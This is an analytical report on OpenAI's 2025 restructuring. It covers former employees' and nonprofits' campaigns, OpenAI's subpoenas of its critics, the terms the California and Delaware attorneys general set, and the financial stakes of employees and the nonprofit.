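On 15 May, OpenAI's lawyers sent Bonta a 13-page letter with more detail. They were responding to the Californian coalition's petition of 9 April, not to the former employees, but they answered part of the follow-up letter. They wrote that the nonprofit alone would appoint the PBC's directors and could remove them "at any time, for any reason". The PBC would also need the nonprofit's consent for significant decisions such as a sale or a change to the mission.

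These powers went further than those a controlling shareholder would have by default. But the lawyers also confirmed that the PBC's directors would have to balance the mission against other interests, as the five had feared. Whitmer told Lovely that he was glad the nonprofit could hire and fire directors, but called this "a far cry from the direct control" it already had.

The lawyers admitted that many potential investors had turned OpenAI down. Lovely thought this contradicted a Bloomberg report that the company's October 2024 funding round was oversubscribed, meaning investors had offered more than it wanted to take. Both could be true, since some investors may have declined while others offered more than enough. But if OpenAI was turning money away, its structure was not yet much of an obstacle to raising it.

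In OpenAI's defence, the lawyers argued that it was not unusual for a charity to control a business. They gave the example of the Mozilla Foundation, whose subsidiary makes the Firefox web browser and has earned money from deals with Google and Yahoo. The example supported the new plan better than the one OpenAI had just dropped, under which the charity would not have controlled the business.

The lawyers also told Bonta that it was "just not true" that OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control over its core work, as the coalition had claimed. Lovely pointed out that this was the publicly understood plan when the coalition wrote its petition. OpenAI had changed the proposal only ten days before the lawyers called the coalition wrong.

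The letter was also hostile to OpenAI's critics. The lawyers wrote that some of the petition's positions "echo those of OpenAI's competitors who stand to gain from its downfall", and mentioned Musk nearly 20 times. Meanwhile, OpenAI was emailing coalition members to propose a partnership "built on trust, transparency, and shared goals". Orson Aguilar, a coalition leader, forwarded both documents to Lovely and complained that the company was "now implying that we are working with Musk".

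The group behind the April letter also replied, although the lawyers had not named it. It told Lovely that none of its signatories worked for OpenAI's competitors and that it had taken no money from competitors, including Musk. A few of the former employees who signed the court brief did work at a competitor, Anthropic. But the coalition and Musk were arguing about the same charity's duties, so it's not surprising that some of their arguments were similar.

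A former employee who had signed the 2023 staff letter, whom Lovely did not name, called the lawyers' denial that money had motivated the signatories "a blatant lie". "People had millions of dollars on the line, myself included," they wrote, recalling many conversations with colleagues about how the crisis would affect the tender offer.

This is the most direct evidence that money influenced the staff revolt, though it comes from one anonymous signatory out of more than 700. The same person wrote that many employees already distrusted Altman and signed because they thought the company would otherwise collapse. That agrees with what Sutskever and Campbell later said under oath. Employees with millions of dollars in OpenAI shares also had a financial reason to keep the company from collapsing, so the two motives are hard to separate.

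The former employee also described the new board as "packed with a supermajority of Sam loyalists". If so, its power to remove the PBC's directors would do little to restrain Altman.

### The subpoenas

OpenAI soon began to investigate its critics through Musk's lawsuit, in which each side could use subpoenas to demand documents from outsiders. By mid-October 2025, at least seven nonprofits that had criticised OpenAI had received subpoenas from it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). They included Encode, which had helped organise the April letter; the Midas Project, which had co-published *The OpenAI Files*; and the San Francisco Foundation, which had helped lead the petition.

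In August, OpenAI served separate subpoenas on Encode and its general counsel, Calvin, according to *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025). Calvin had signed both letters to the attorneys general. In a post quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15*, he wrote that a sheriff's deputy came to his door as he and his wife sat down to dinner. On 19 August, a man with legal documents came to the home of Tyler Johnston, the founder and only employee of the Midas Project, according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025).

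OpenAI asked the groups who funded them and requested all their communications mentioning Musk, Meta or Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, according to Particle News's summary of the subpoenas. It asked Johnston for his communications with journalists and others, according to The Decoder. It also asked Calvin for all his private communications about SB 53, a Californian bill on transparency and whistleblower protection at large AI companies. Calvin did not speak publicly until October, after the governor had signed the bill, because he did not want to distract from it.

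Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company was checking whether its newer critics had coordinated with Musk and who was paying for their campaigns. He pointed out that Encode had taken Musk's side in the lawsuit early on, and said using a sheriff to deliver a subpoena was standard procedure.

This was a reasonable explanation for asking Encode about its contacts with Musk, because Encode had filed a brief supporting part of his request for an injunction. It was a weaker reason for questioning the other six groups, which had no part in the lawsuit. It also didn't explain why OpenAI needed Calvin's messages about SB 53, which had little to do with whether the company had broken its promises to Musk.

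Calvin believed OpenAI was using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics, and the demand about SB 53 is the best evidence for his view. Kwon replied that OpenAI had not opposed the bill and had only submitted comments about making it consistent with other standards. Encode, the Midas Project and the San Francisco Foundation all denied taking money from Musk. The documents about Musk and Meta that OpenAI wanted from Calvin did not exist, according to a San Francisco Standard report cited by Gizmodo.

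Some recipients of the subpoenas reported that insurers had refused to cover them and that the legal work had slowed them down. The attorneys general were still reviewing the restructuring that summer, so campaigners had less time to work on the issue when their efforts could have made the most difference.

Particle News reported that some OpenAI employees publicly questioned the subpoenas. They took a risk that the four then-current employees who signed "Right to Warn" in 2024 had avoided by staying anonymous. But an employee could object to how OpenAI treated its critics and still support the restructuring.

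## Did former employees shape the conditions set in October 2025?

OpenAI was negotiating with the attorneys general of California and Delaware while it was sending subpoenas to its critics. In October 2025, both attorneys general agreed not to object to the restructuring in return for about 20 commitments. These gave the former employees part of what they had asked for on safety and oversight, but nothing on the profit caps or the ownership of AGI. The former employees may well have influenced the safety terms, though no official appears to have said so publicly.

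### What the two states required

California's terms are in a memorandum of understanding dated 27 October, which Bonta's office and OpenAI signed. Delaware's are in a statement of no objection that Jennings issued the next day. The two documents match almost paragraph for paragraph, though OpenAI also promised California that it would keep its headquarters in the state. Under the text published by the California Attorney General, a San Francisco court would settle any dispute over the memorandum, and neither side can end it without the other's written consent.

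The nonprofit holds special shares, called Class N, that give it the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors. It can also remove them. Hedley and three allies explained in Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) that the PBC's shareholders can also remove up to a third of its directors in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote. If votes follow shareholdings and the nonprofit votes its 26% against, a removal would need about 90% of the remaining votes, so Microsoft could block it with its stake of roughly 27%. Even if a removal succeeded, the nonprofit would choose the replacements.

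The PBC needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or create most kinds of new shares that carry a vote on directors.

The PBC's directors must consider "only the Mission" on safety and security, and may not weigh stockholders' financial interests. On everything else they can balance the two, as in any PBC. Hedley gives the example of a model that needs two more months of testing, which the directors could no longer lawfully release early to satisfy impatient investors. But they could consider investors' interests when deciding whether to lobby against a law, a gap that Hedley and his co-authors regretted.

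The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can order the PBC to reduce a risk or halt a release, even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Its chair, Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, is not on the PBC's board, but he can attend all the board's meetings and receives the same information as its directors. According to 80,000 Hours, the other members in November 2025 were D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman.

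It is unclear how much "safety and security" covers. The September 2024 resolution that set out the committee's powers is not public. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, pointed out that if the committee can define the term itself, it could restrict releases almost without limit.

In October 2025, Kolter was the only director on the nonprofit's board who did not also sit on the for-profit's board. The states gave OpenAI a year to add at least one more such director, and it appointed Paul Christiano about six weeks before the deadline, according to the OpenAI Report Card.

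The nonprofit must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change in who controls the PBC, a change to the PBC's mission or any serious reduction in its own Class N rights. The state can hire experts to review any such proposal at the nonprofit's expense. Some of the nonprofit's directors must be available to meet Bonta's office twice a year, and senior PBC staff must be available to meet it every quarter.

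The nonprofit received a 26% stake in the PBC, then worth about $130 billion, and a warrant entitling it to more shares if their value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The California memorandum gives neither figure. In it, Bonta's office relied on OpenAI's assurance that the deal was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit. Hedley and his co-authors worried that the warrant would tempt the nonprofit's directors to favour speed when the public needed caution.

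### How the terms compare with the April letter

The table lists the six safeguards first, then the demands about the board. The numbers refer to paragraphs in the California memorandum (CA) and the Delaware statement (DE).

| The April letter's demand | Final terms | Result | Deciding clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit comes second to the charitable purpose | It does so only in safety and security decisions | Partly met | CA 8, DE 6 |
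| Leaders have a duty to the purpose that attorneys general can enforce | The nonprofit's directors have this duty, but the PBC's directors must put the mission first only on safety and security | Partly met | CA 5 and 8, DE 4 and 6 |
| Investors' profits stay capped | The caps go, and the nonprofit gets shares and a warrant | Not met | None |
| Most directors are independent | The PBC's board must have an independent majority | Met | CA 15, DE 13 |
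| AGI belongs to the nonprofit | The PBC can sell AGI like any other product | Not met | None |
| OpenAI keeps its promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival close to AGI, and assist it | The PBC must publish the Charter and use its principles, but the promise is not in the PBC's founding document | Partly met | CA 4, DE 3 |
| Directors who undermined the board's decision on restructuring leave | Nobody has to leave | Not met | None |
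| Most directors have no personal interest in the business | The PBC's board judges its own members' interests | Partly met | CA 15, DE 13 |
| The board knows enough to spot conflicts with the mission | Directors on both boards get training, but only in their legal duties | Not met | CA 21, DE 19 |
| The board has the staff and budget for oversight | The PBC must supply what the nonprofit reasonably needs, free of charge | Met | CA 13, DE 11 |
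| Directors get regular information and prompt answers | The safety committee's chair gets whatever the PBC's directors get | Partly met | CA 10, DE 8 |
| The attorneys general supervise the changes | They get regular meetings, advance notice and paid experts | Met | CA 18–20, DE 16–18 |

That makes three demands met, five partly met and four not met. Some of these results are debatable. Hedley and his co-authors counted the promise to assist a rival as kept, because OpenAI had to recommit to the whole Charter. But they acknowledged that the promise would legally bind the company only if it were in the PBC's certificate of incorporation, its founding document. OpenAI could also publish the Charter for years without planning how to carry out the promise.

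Whether the PBC's board has an independent majority also depends on whether directors with business ties to OpenAI count as independent. Obsolete noted that Altman is an employee and that three other directors, Taylor, D'Angelo and Adebayo Ogunlesi, run businesses that are OpenAI customers or could profit from its success. Without those four, only half of the PBC's eight directors at the time would have been independent. The PBC's board decided that the other three qualified, and the attorneys general apparently accepted this.

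The demand for staff and budget looks fully met, and the clause is unusually generous. If the nonprofit and the PBC disagree about what the nonprofit needs, the nonprofit's board decides, but the directors have to ask for the resources. Whitmer told 80,000 Hours that it would be "a big failure mode" if four part-time volunteers had to do the committee's work without staff.

The information clause is weaker. Kolter has a right to everything the PBC's directors receive, but managers who misled the directors would probably mislead him too. Toner and McCauley said Altman had misled the old board. Kolter's committee could bypass managers by questioning OpenAI's researchers directly, since the nonprofit can ask for access to the PBC's employees.

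The terms also fell short of what the follow-up letter of 12 May asked for. The PBC's certificate puts the mission first only on safety and security, and the nonprofit can dismiss directors but not executives. To replace the chief executive, the nonprofit would have to persuade the PBC's directors to do it or replace enough of those directors.

The lost safeguard on AGI mattered to the former employees. In April Hedley had told the Associated Press that he was ultimately worried about "who owns and controls this technology once it's created". Microsoft's earlier contract gave it no right to AGI, so the nonprofit could have decided not to sell the technology at all. Under a new agreement announced on the same day as the restructuring, Microsoft can commercialise OpenAI's technology, including AGI, until 2032. Hedley and his co-authors called this "a poignant loss", though they recognised that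 nonprofit ownership of AGI would have been hard to combine with a stock-market listing.

### How former employees reacted

Hedley and his co-authors called the result "a substantial improvement" on the December 2024 plan, but they still thought the restructuring "plainly does not advance" the charitable mission. They were most pleased with the rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions and with the nonprofit's power to stop a release. They thought the nonprofit's power to choose the PBC's directors would mean little if those directors were loyal mainly to the company, because the two boards had the same members apart from Kolter.

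Markov, who had accused OpenAI in April of using its Charter as a "smoke screen", was more positive. He said the outcome was better than he had expected, Obsolete reported. He also thought the overlap between the boards was less of a problem than it looked, because the nonprofit's directors still have a legal duty to the mission that the attorneys general can enforce. This is true, but an attorney general would first have to learn of a breach and then be willing to sue.

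Steven Adler, who had signed both the court brief and the April letter, wanted a more independent safety committee. He told CalMatters that "a truly independent body" would protect the mission better than "one that feels any pull toward profits" (*OpenAI just cut a deal with California*, 2025). On the day OpenAI completed the restructuring, he argued in a New York Times opinion article that the public should not trust the company's assurances about safety.

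Their verdicts depended partly on what they compared the deal with. Whitmer, who was never an OpenAI employee, thought the deal was certainly better than the December plan, hard to call great compared with the previous structure, and "just a bad deal compared to what OpenAI should have been".

The group later became more critical. In September 2026, Not for Private Gain (2026) called the restructuring "a major loss for the public", though it still described the nonprofit's role in safety decisions as valuable. Five people from Encode and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology signed the report, which listed none of them as a former OpenAI employee.

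### What would show influence?

Good evidence that the former employees shaped the conditions would include an official saying that they had changed the office's thinking, records showing that they had met the lawyers who wrote the terms, or terms that repeated unusual wording from one of their letters. Timing would also be good evidence if OpenAI had refused a condition but accepted it soon after the former employees asked for it, and nobody else had been asking for it.

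None of the officials' known statements credits former employees. Jennings's announcement, published by the Delaware Department of Justice, credits her own office and Bonta's and names no outside group. Bonta attributed the concessions to "extensive negotiations with OpenAI" in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025). OpenAI said it had completed the recapitalization after nearly a year of "constructive dialogue" with the two offices, the San Mateo Daily Journal reported.

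This silence is only weak evidence that the former employees had no influence. Elected officials like to take credit, and naming a campaign group could make a legal decision look political. The closest thing to an acknowledgement came from a lawyer in Jennings's office, who told the Financial Times that the Charter "was important to us" and was one of the key concessions. The April letter had called for preserving the Charter's promise to assist a rival, but the lawyer did not say who had persuaded the office that the Charter was important.

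Bloomberg's *OpenAI Restructure Paves Way for IPO and AI Spending Spree* (2025) listed former employees, along with Musk and nonprofit leaders, among those who had pushed back against the restructuring. This shows that their opposition was visible, but it doesn't show that the states took their advice.

The evidence on meetings suggests that OpenAI had more direct access to the attorneys general than former employees did. In its May 2025 letter to Bonta, OpenAI (2025) referred to facts its lawyers had already "discussed in detail" with his office. Altman wrote that he had spoken to Bonta two weeks before the deal and told him that OpenAI would not threaten to leave California "if sued". Whitmer's organisation made submissions to both states, but there seems to be no public record of a meeting between former employees and either attorney general's office.

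Altman's remark also suggests that a lawsuit was still possible in mid-October, about the time OpenAI gave California formal notice of the deal. If so, the states could still press for better terms, and outside support for a lawsuit could have helped them.

The April 2025 letter did not cause the two reviews, because both had begun before it was sent. Jennings began hers in October 2024. Bonta said in October 2025 that his office had been investigating for "the last year and a half", which would put the start at about April 2024, well before OpenAI published its plan. He may have been rounding up or counting an earlier inquiry. Even if his investigation began with the questions his office sent in December 2024, it had been running for four months when the former employees wrote to him.

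But the letter could still have influenced an investigation that began without it. The states negotiated most of the detailed terms after OpenAI revised its plan in May, and by then both offices had the April letter and its follow-up.

### The strongest case for their influence

Of the October conditions, the rule on safety decisions is the one former employees most likely shaped. On 12 May Hedley and his allies asked the states to write the mission's priority into the PBC's certificate of incorporation. Three days later OpenAI's lawyers told Bonta that the PBC's directors would balance the mission against other interests. By October OpenAI had given way on safety and security, accepting a clause in the certificate that forbids such balancing on those issues.

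The shared wording is little evidence that former employees shaped the conditions. The Not For Private Gain letter and the final clause both mention "pecuniary interests", but that phrase comes from Delaware's law on public benefit corporations. The letter's more distinctive request, that directors owe their "primary fiduciary duty" to the mission and the Charter, is missing from the California memorandum.

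OpenAI also came under pressure over ChatGPT's safety between May and October. In August, the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager, sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT had coached him on how to kill himself. In September, Bonta and Jennings warned OpenAI of "serious concerns" about the chatbot's safety, especially for children and teenagers, according to WHYY's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety*. They wrote that OpenAI's charitable mission required it to deploy AI safely and that their offices would enforce this.

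The former employees had been making the same connection between safety and the charitable purpose since April, so their argument may have helped the two officials see the deaths as a matter of charity law. But officials who supervise a charity whose purpose is to make AI benefit humanity could easily have made the connection themselves. The final terms include a commitment to reduce risks to teenagers, which the April letter did not request and almost certainly came from these events.

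### From price to control

One interpretation is that the former employees moved the debate from what the nonprofit's assets were worth to who should control the technology. Much of the early debate was about money. In December 2024, California asked what the assets were worth and how OpenAI would transfer them. When the company confirmed its original plan, Robert Weissman's group, Public Citizen, called for the full value to go to a separate charity in *OpenAI Restructuring Plan Must Require Payback of Assets’ Value to Independent Charity*. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of Californian nonprofits, made a similar demand and still wanted the assets moved after the October 2025 deal.

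If the states had adopted that approach, OpenAI might have paid a very large sum to an independent foundation and ended nonprofit control. The April letter argued that this would violate the charitable purpose however much OpenAI paid. The final terms are much closer to the letter's position, since most of them concern the mission, directors and safety, and the nonprofit keeps its power to choose the PBC's board. Jennings listed prioritising the safety mission and keeping nonprofit control as her first two aims, ahead of fair treatment for the nonprofit in the deal.

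However, she published that list after the negotiations, and wrote that these had been her aims from the beginning. Encode had already told the federal court in December 2024 that the nonprofit should not sell control of AGI at any price, so the former employees weren't the first to make the argument. They probably made it more persuasive, because they could say that OpenAI's leaders had told them nonprofit control was essential. If the campaign changed the debate, Encode and the legal scholars deserve part of the credit.

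### Would the states have reached the same terms anyway?

On another view, the two offices would have insisted on these conditions without hearing from any former employee. Delaware's case law already required the nonprofit's directors to protect its charitable purpose. OpenAI's Charter and Altman's Senate testimony gave the states a list of safeguards. The offices' authority over the business also depended on the nonprofit's control of it, so they had their own reason to preserve that control.

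Several of the terms needed little outside pressure because they drew on OpenAI's existing practices or plans. The safety committee already had its powers under the September 2024 resolution, and OpenAI agreed to continue its "current practice". The states made those powers much harder to remove. The Not for Private Gain letter of April 2025 did not mention the committee in its demands. OpenAI had also been considering special voting rights for the nonprofit since February, and told California in May that the nonprofit would be able to remove the PBC's directors.

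This explanation is convincing for those terms but less so for the mission's priority on safety, which OpenAI resisted for longer. It also assumes that the states would have been equally willing to fight without the campaigners. Whitmer's belief that campaigners had put "wind at their back" is plausible, although he was judging his own work. A lawsuit against OpenAI would have been expensive and politically risky. Obsolete noted that OpenAI executives had told the Wall Street Journal the company might leave California if it did not get its way.

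There is no way to know what Bonta and Jennings would have done without the letters, but they would most likely still have kept some form of nonprofit control and a safety committee. This is less certain for the Charter and the strict rule on safety decisions.

### Control in name only?

The harshest critics thought OpenAI had kept the appearance of nonprofit control and got almost everything else it wanted. The newsletter Obsolete argued that the final plan largely resembled the one OpenAI had originally wanted, while the press and public treated it as a victory for the opposition. Even OpenAI employees told the newsletter they were glad the nonprofit would stay in control.

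Investors got ordinary shares with no cap on profits, and Microsoft kept its access to OpenAI's technology even after AGI. Obsolete judged the deal a modest win on governance and an enormous loss on the profit caps. It also argued that the law allowed the restructuring only if OpenAI could show that the new structure would serve the mission better than the existing one. Bonta's office made no such finding in the memorandum. It agreed not to object, relying on what OpenAI had told it.

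Weissman thought even the governance terms were mostly for show. In Public Citizen's *New OpenAI Restructuring Subordinating Nonprofit to For-profit is ‘Impermissible’*, he described the deal as an attempt to keep the nonprofit "at the beck and call" of the business. Two members of EyesOnOpenAI made similar complaints to CalMatters. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation saw "a bazillion conflicts of interest" in letting the same people sit on both boards, and Orson Aguilar thought nothing meaningful had changed.

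These critics are right about the financial terms. The states left out the profit caps and the nonprofit's ownership of AGI, the two April safeguards that would have limited what investors could earn from the technology. The demands they met in full, for independent directors, resources and regular supervision, required much smaller concessions from OpenAI.

The terms have some force on safety, despite the charge that they are only for show. Delaying a major release could cost investors billions of dollars, and the PBC's directors must not consider that cost in safety decisions. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, thought the agreement provided for a "pretty active role" for the committee. According to Not for Private Gain, Kolter later testified that the committee had formally requested delays twice.

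But the committee's members still have to be willing to use that power, and three of the four also sat on the board of the company they were supposed to restrain. Hedley and his co-authors saw another danger in the nonprofit's Class N shares. If most of the nonprofit's directors were loyal primarily to the PBC, they wrote, the shares would mainly strengthen those directors against big investors such as Microsoft.

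## What do employees and alumni stand to gain or lose in money?

The October 2025 restructuring ended the profit caps, the change OpenAI's critics disliked most. Removing the caps also raised the possible payout for everyone who held equity in the business, including some of those critics. Current and former employees have sold roughly $15 billion of that equity since late 2024. The former employees who opposed the restructuring were often arguing against their own financial interest, though signing a letter or a brief probably cost most of them little.

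### Units instead of shares

The capped-profit company paid its staff partly in profit participation units (PPUs). Most technology companies offer restricted stock units, which turn into shares once someone has worked there long enough, or options to buy shares at a fixed price. OpenAI offered PPUs instead, according to Sherwood News.

A PPU was a claim on OpenAI's future profits up to a limit, whereas a share is part-ownership of a company and can gain value without limit as the company grows. Staff also needed OpenAI's approval to transfer their units, according to AllMind AI's *OpenAI employees say company has thwarted efforts to donate equity*, a summary of a news report. In practice, a unit was worth whatever an investor would pay for it when OpenAI allowed a sale.

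OpenAI does not seem to have published the limit on employees' units. A forum post, *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, found that the company negotiated its later caps with each investor, and that Altman described them in 2021 as "single digits", meaning less than ten times the investment. The post could not establish how employee equity worked.

In a hypothetical example, an employee receives units worth $1 million, with a payout limit of ten times that amount. If the company becomes thirty times as valuable, she collects $10 million, while the same stake in ordinary shares would be worth $30 million. Once her units reach the limit, she gains nothing from further growth. This is worse for her financially, but it helps address the worry that people will rush to build AGI for the money.

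The recapitalization replaced these capped claims with ordinary shares in the PBC. Employees had sold units for about $430 each in October 2025, and by the following month a share had an estimated fair market value of about $483, according to HR Grapevine's *OpenAI (finally) resumes program allowing staff to donate equity to charity* (2025). The 12% rise may partly reflect the smaller share of future profits that OpenAI now owed the nonprofit. It is only a rough indication of what employees gained, because a price negotiated with investors is not strictly comparable to an estimate of fair value.

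### What the nonprofit exchanged

Under the caps, the nonprofit would have been paid last, so it could have received an enormous sum or nothing. As a shareholder, it gets a fixed percentage of the company's value.

Suppose the capped claims add up to $300 billion. This figure and the total returns in the table are invented, although the judge in Musk's case put the cap at more than $250 billion. The table leaves out the nonprofit's capped stake and the warrant it received in 2025.

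| Total the business returns | Nonprofit under the caps | Nonprofit with 26% of shares | Everyone else under the caps | Everyone else with 74% of shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $0 | $52 billion | $200 billion | $148 billion |
| $405 billion | $105 billion | $105 billion | $300 billion | $300 billion |
| $1 trillion | $700 billion | $260 billion | $300 billion | $740 billion |
| $3 trillion | $2.7 trillion | $780 billion | $300 billion | $2.22 trillion |

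The two arrangements pay the nonprofit the same amount at a total value of about $405 billion, which is $300 billion divided by 0.74. The nonprofit does better with shares below that value, but the caps would have paid it more above that, by an amount that grows as the value rises. At $1 trillion, the change moves $440 billion from the nonprofit to investors and employees.

The answer also depends on the total capped claims, which were not fixed. If OpenAI had raised another $40 billion with returns capped at ten times the investment, it would have added $400 billion of claims ahead of the nonprofit. A $1 trillion return would then have left the nonprofit $300 billion, not much more than its shares would bring. The forum post cites press reports that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025, though OpenAI has not acknowledged this. At that rate, $300 billion of claims would pass $1 trillion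 in seven years, and the nonprofit would get nothing from a $1 trillion return.

So the exchange was not necessarily bad for the nonprofit. It looks worst if OpenAI succeeds on the enormous scale it was planning for in 2019, the outcome the caps were meant for.

Altman's stake was a sensitive subject with staff. According to Fortune (2024), he told an all-hands meeting in September 2024 that there were no plans for a "giant equity stake", after reports that OpenAI had considered giving him 7% of the company, worth about $10 billion.

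### Who could sell

Until OpenAI goes public, employees can sell their equity mainly through tender offers, and the company sets the terms. *Hundreds of OpenAI's current and ex-employees are about to get a huge payday* (Goldman, 2024) reports that the early offers made it harder for former employees to take part and penalised those who had joined competitors. A former employee could hold equity worth millions of dollars on paper but need OpenAI's goodwill to turn any of it into cash, so even those who had never signed an exit agreement had good reason not to annoy the company.

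In June 2024, the month after the exit agreements became public, OpenAI said current and former employees would take part in its stock sales on equal terms. Newsio's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024) reported the change, citing a document the company had shared with equity holders.

Six months later, SoftBank offered to buy up to $1.6 billion of stock from about 400 people, who could each sell at most $10 million. Current employees could sell the full amount, but OpenAI assured former employees of only $2 million each. The eligible stock was worth $2 billion, so if everyone had wanted to sell, former employees would have been left with the $400 million that SoftBank did not buy. The rules no longer seemed to exclude competitors. Goldman noted that three of Anthropic's founders, who had left OpenAI in 2021, appeared to qualify.

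Fortune (2025) reported that current and former employees could sell shares in the October 2025 sale only if they had worked at OpenAI for at least two years, and that the company's investors could not sell. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reportedly closes new $6.6B secondary sale at $500B valuation* (2025) instead said sellers must have held their shares for two years, which is stricter for long-serving staff with recent grants. The buyers included Thrive Capital, SoftBank and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI hits $500 billion valuation after share sale*.

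OpenAI itself bought the employees' shares in August 2026, according to CTech's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain*. Earlier entries in the table come from Victor and Woo's *OpenAI Wraps Up Tender as AI Talent War Heats Up* and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation* (2024), which covers the sale that Altman's dismissal had put in doubt.

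| Date | Valuation of OpenAI | Amount | Buyer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | About $27 billion | Unknown | Investors | Victor and Woo |
| February 2024 | $86 billion | About $1 billion planned | Led by Thrive Capital | Bloomberg |
| December 2024 | $157 billion | Up to $1.6 billion | SoftBank | Goldman |
| By August 2025 | $300 billion | $1 billion | SoftBank | Fortune |
| October 2025 | $500 billion | $6.6 billion | Thrive, SoftBank and others | RTÉ |
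| August 2026 | $852 billion | About $7 billion | OpenAI | CTech |

A unit sold for $210 in the SoftBank offer of December 2024 and for roughly twice that in the October 2025 sale. Former employees who opposed the restructuring in spring 2025 and kept their equity became much richer over the same months.

### Giving equity away

Some employees wanted to give equity to charity, which can provide much more than selling it and donating the proceeds. For example, if someone sells $1 million of units that cost her almost nothing and pays $285,000 in tax, she has $715,000 left to give. If she donates the units directly, the charity gets the full $1 million. That is 40% more, the largest benefit AllMind AI mentions.

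OpenAI allowed donations of equity in 2021 and 2022, then stopped, with at least one exception in 2023. Messages seen by CNBC and reported by Newsio (2024) said future rounds would probably be open "to active employees only". The company said it had delayed donations because it needed to control who appeared on its list of owners. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that funding rounds and the restructuring came first.

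AllMind AI also raises the possibility that OpenAI worried AI safety nonprofits would become part-owners and interfere with its commercial plans. There is no public evidence that this was the company's reason for the halt. But many of the people who had left over safety would presumably have given to such groups, so the halt reduced what they could give.

Donations resumed in November 2025, after the restructuring and about 18 months after OpenAI first told staff to expect them. Former employees could take part after all. HR Grapevine reported that the deadline was shorter than the 20 business days required for a tender offer, and that some people struggled to get tax advice in time. Others had already sold some of the units they might have donated.

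### Who owns OpenAI, and when it might list

At the recapitalization, the nonprofit received 26% of OpenAI and Microsoft roughly 27%, which left about 47% for current and former employees and other investors. By January 2026, OpenAI had distributed about $80 billion of vested equity to employees and reserved stock worth another 10% of the company for future grants, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI sets aside 10% equity pool for employees as valuation talks accelerate* (2026), which cites The Information. At the October valuation of $500 billion, $80 billion is 16% of the company, and adding the reserve brings the total to 26%, the same share the nonprofit received. Employees probably hold less than that, because the $80 billion may include shares they have since sold.

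All these percentages are probably out of date, because OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026. If it sold only new shares, and its $852 billion valuation included the new money, each existing percentage fell by about a seventh. The nonprofit would then own about 22%, worth around $190 billion. Most of its wealth is this stake rather than cash it can give away, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy pointed out when the stake was worth about $130 billion.

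There is no public securities filing to check this against, because the registration document OpenAI submitted in June 2026 is confidential. OpenAI will have to publish its main shareholders' stakes before it can sell shares to the public.

Employees will have to wait for a listing. *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) reported that, days after the June filing, 42 state attorneys general were investigating OpenAI over its treatment of users, including children. In September, Altman ruled out a listing in 2026, saying that OpenAI had a lot of safety work to do and that he was happy to do it as a private company, according to *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says* (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026). *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026) said that the markets were not the reason. But The New York Times had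 reported in June that OpenAI was considering a delay because technology stocks were volatile, according to CTech. Safety work and market volatility may both have played a part. By November, Brockman expected the company to be ready in 2027.

If OpenAI listed on a stock exchange, former employees would no longer depend on the company to let them into its next share sale. Shareholders in a listed company can normally sell whenever they like after an initial waiting period. This would matter to people who want to criticise OpenAI as well as to those who want money to buy a house.

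### Does speaking against one's interest make a critic more credible?

Markov told Goldman that he had more to lose than to gain by taking part in Musk's case, because so much of his savings was in OpenAI equity. People tend to trust a witness like this more, and reasonably so, since a desire to profit from OpenAI cannot explain what he said.

However, Markov also worked at Anthropic. He has not published how much he owned in either company, so it is unclear which company's success would have benefited him more. His OpenAI equity makes the company's insinuation about competitors less convincing, but it doesn't show that he was impartial.

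Signing the brief also carried a smaller expected financial loss than it might seem. If a former employee held $2 million of OpenAI equity, a victory for Musk would halve its value, and the brief raised his chances by one in a thousand, signing would cost her $1,000 on average. These figures are invented, but twelve people asking a judge to read their brief were unlikely to change the odds much. For many people, a grudge against a former boss could outweigh a loss of that size.

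Kokotajlo took a much bigger risk when he refused to sign his exit agreement, because he expected to lose most of his family's wealth whether or not anyone listened to him. His refusal is strong evidence that he was sincere, but not that he was right about AGI. Similarly, Markov's savings do not make his inference about what Altman privately believed more reliable.

Other critics, such as Hedley and the campaigners from outside OpenAI, apparently had no OpenAI money at stake. Motives matter less for the April letter than for the brief, because readers can check the letter's legal arguments themselves but must take the brief's account of what Altman told staff on trust.

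Some signatories may have reduced their stake before they spoke out. SoftBank's offer closed on 24 December 2024, three days before OpenAI published its restructuring plan, and eligible former employees could each sell at least $2 million of their equity. None of the signatories seems to have said whether they sold. If they did, they had less to lose by criticising OpenAI, and enough money not to worry about upsetting a future employer.

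Anyone who discounts a critic for working at Anthropic should also discount a defender of OpenAI who owns its stock. The defender's interest is often easier to see, since ending the caps could directly increase what that stock paid.

### What OpenAI said its employees wanted

OpenAI's lawyers, in a letter to California quoted in *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, accused the coalition of nonprofits of describing the 2023 staff revolt as a "cash grab motivated solely by" employees' financial stakes. The lawyers were probably right that money was not the only motive, but the anonymous signatory's account of the tender offer suggests it was one of several.

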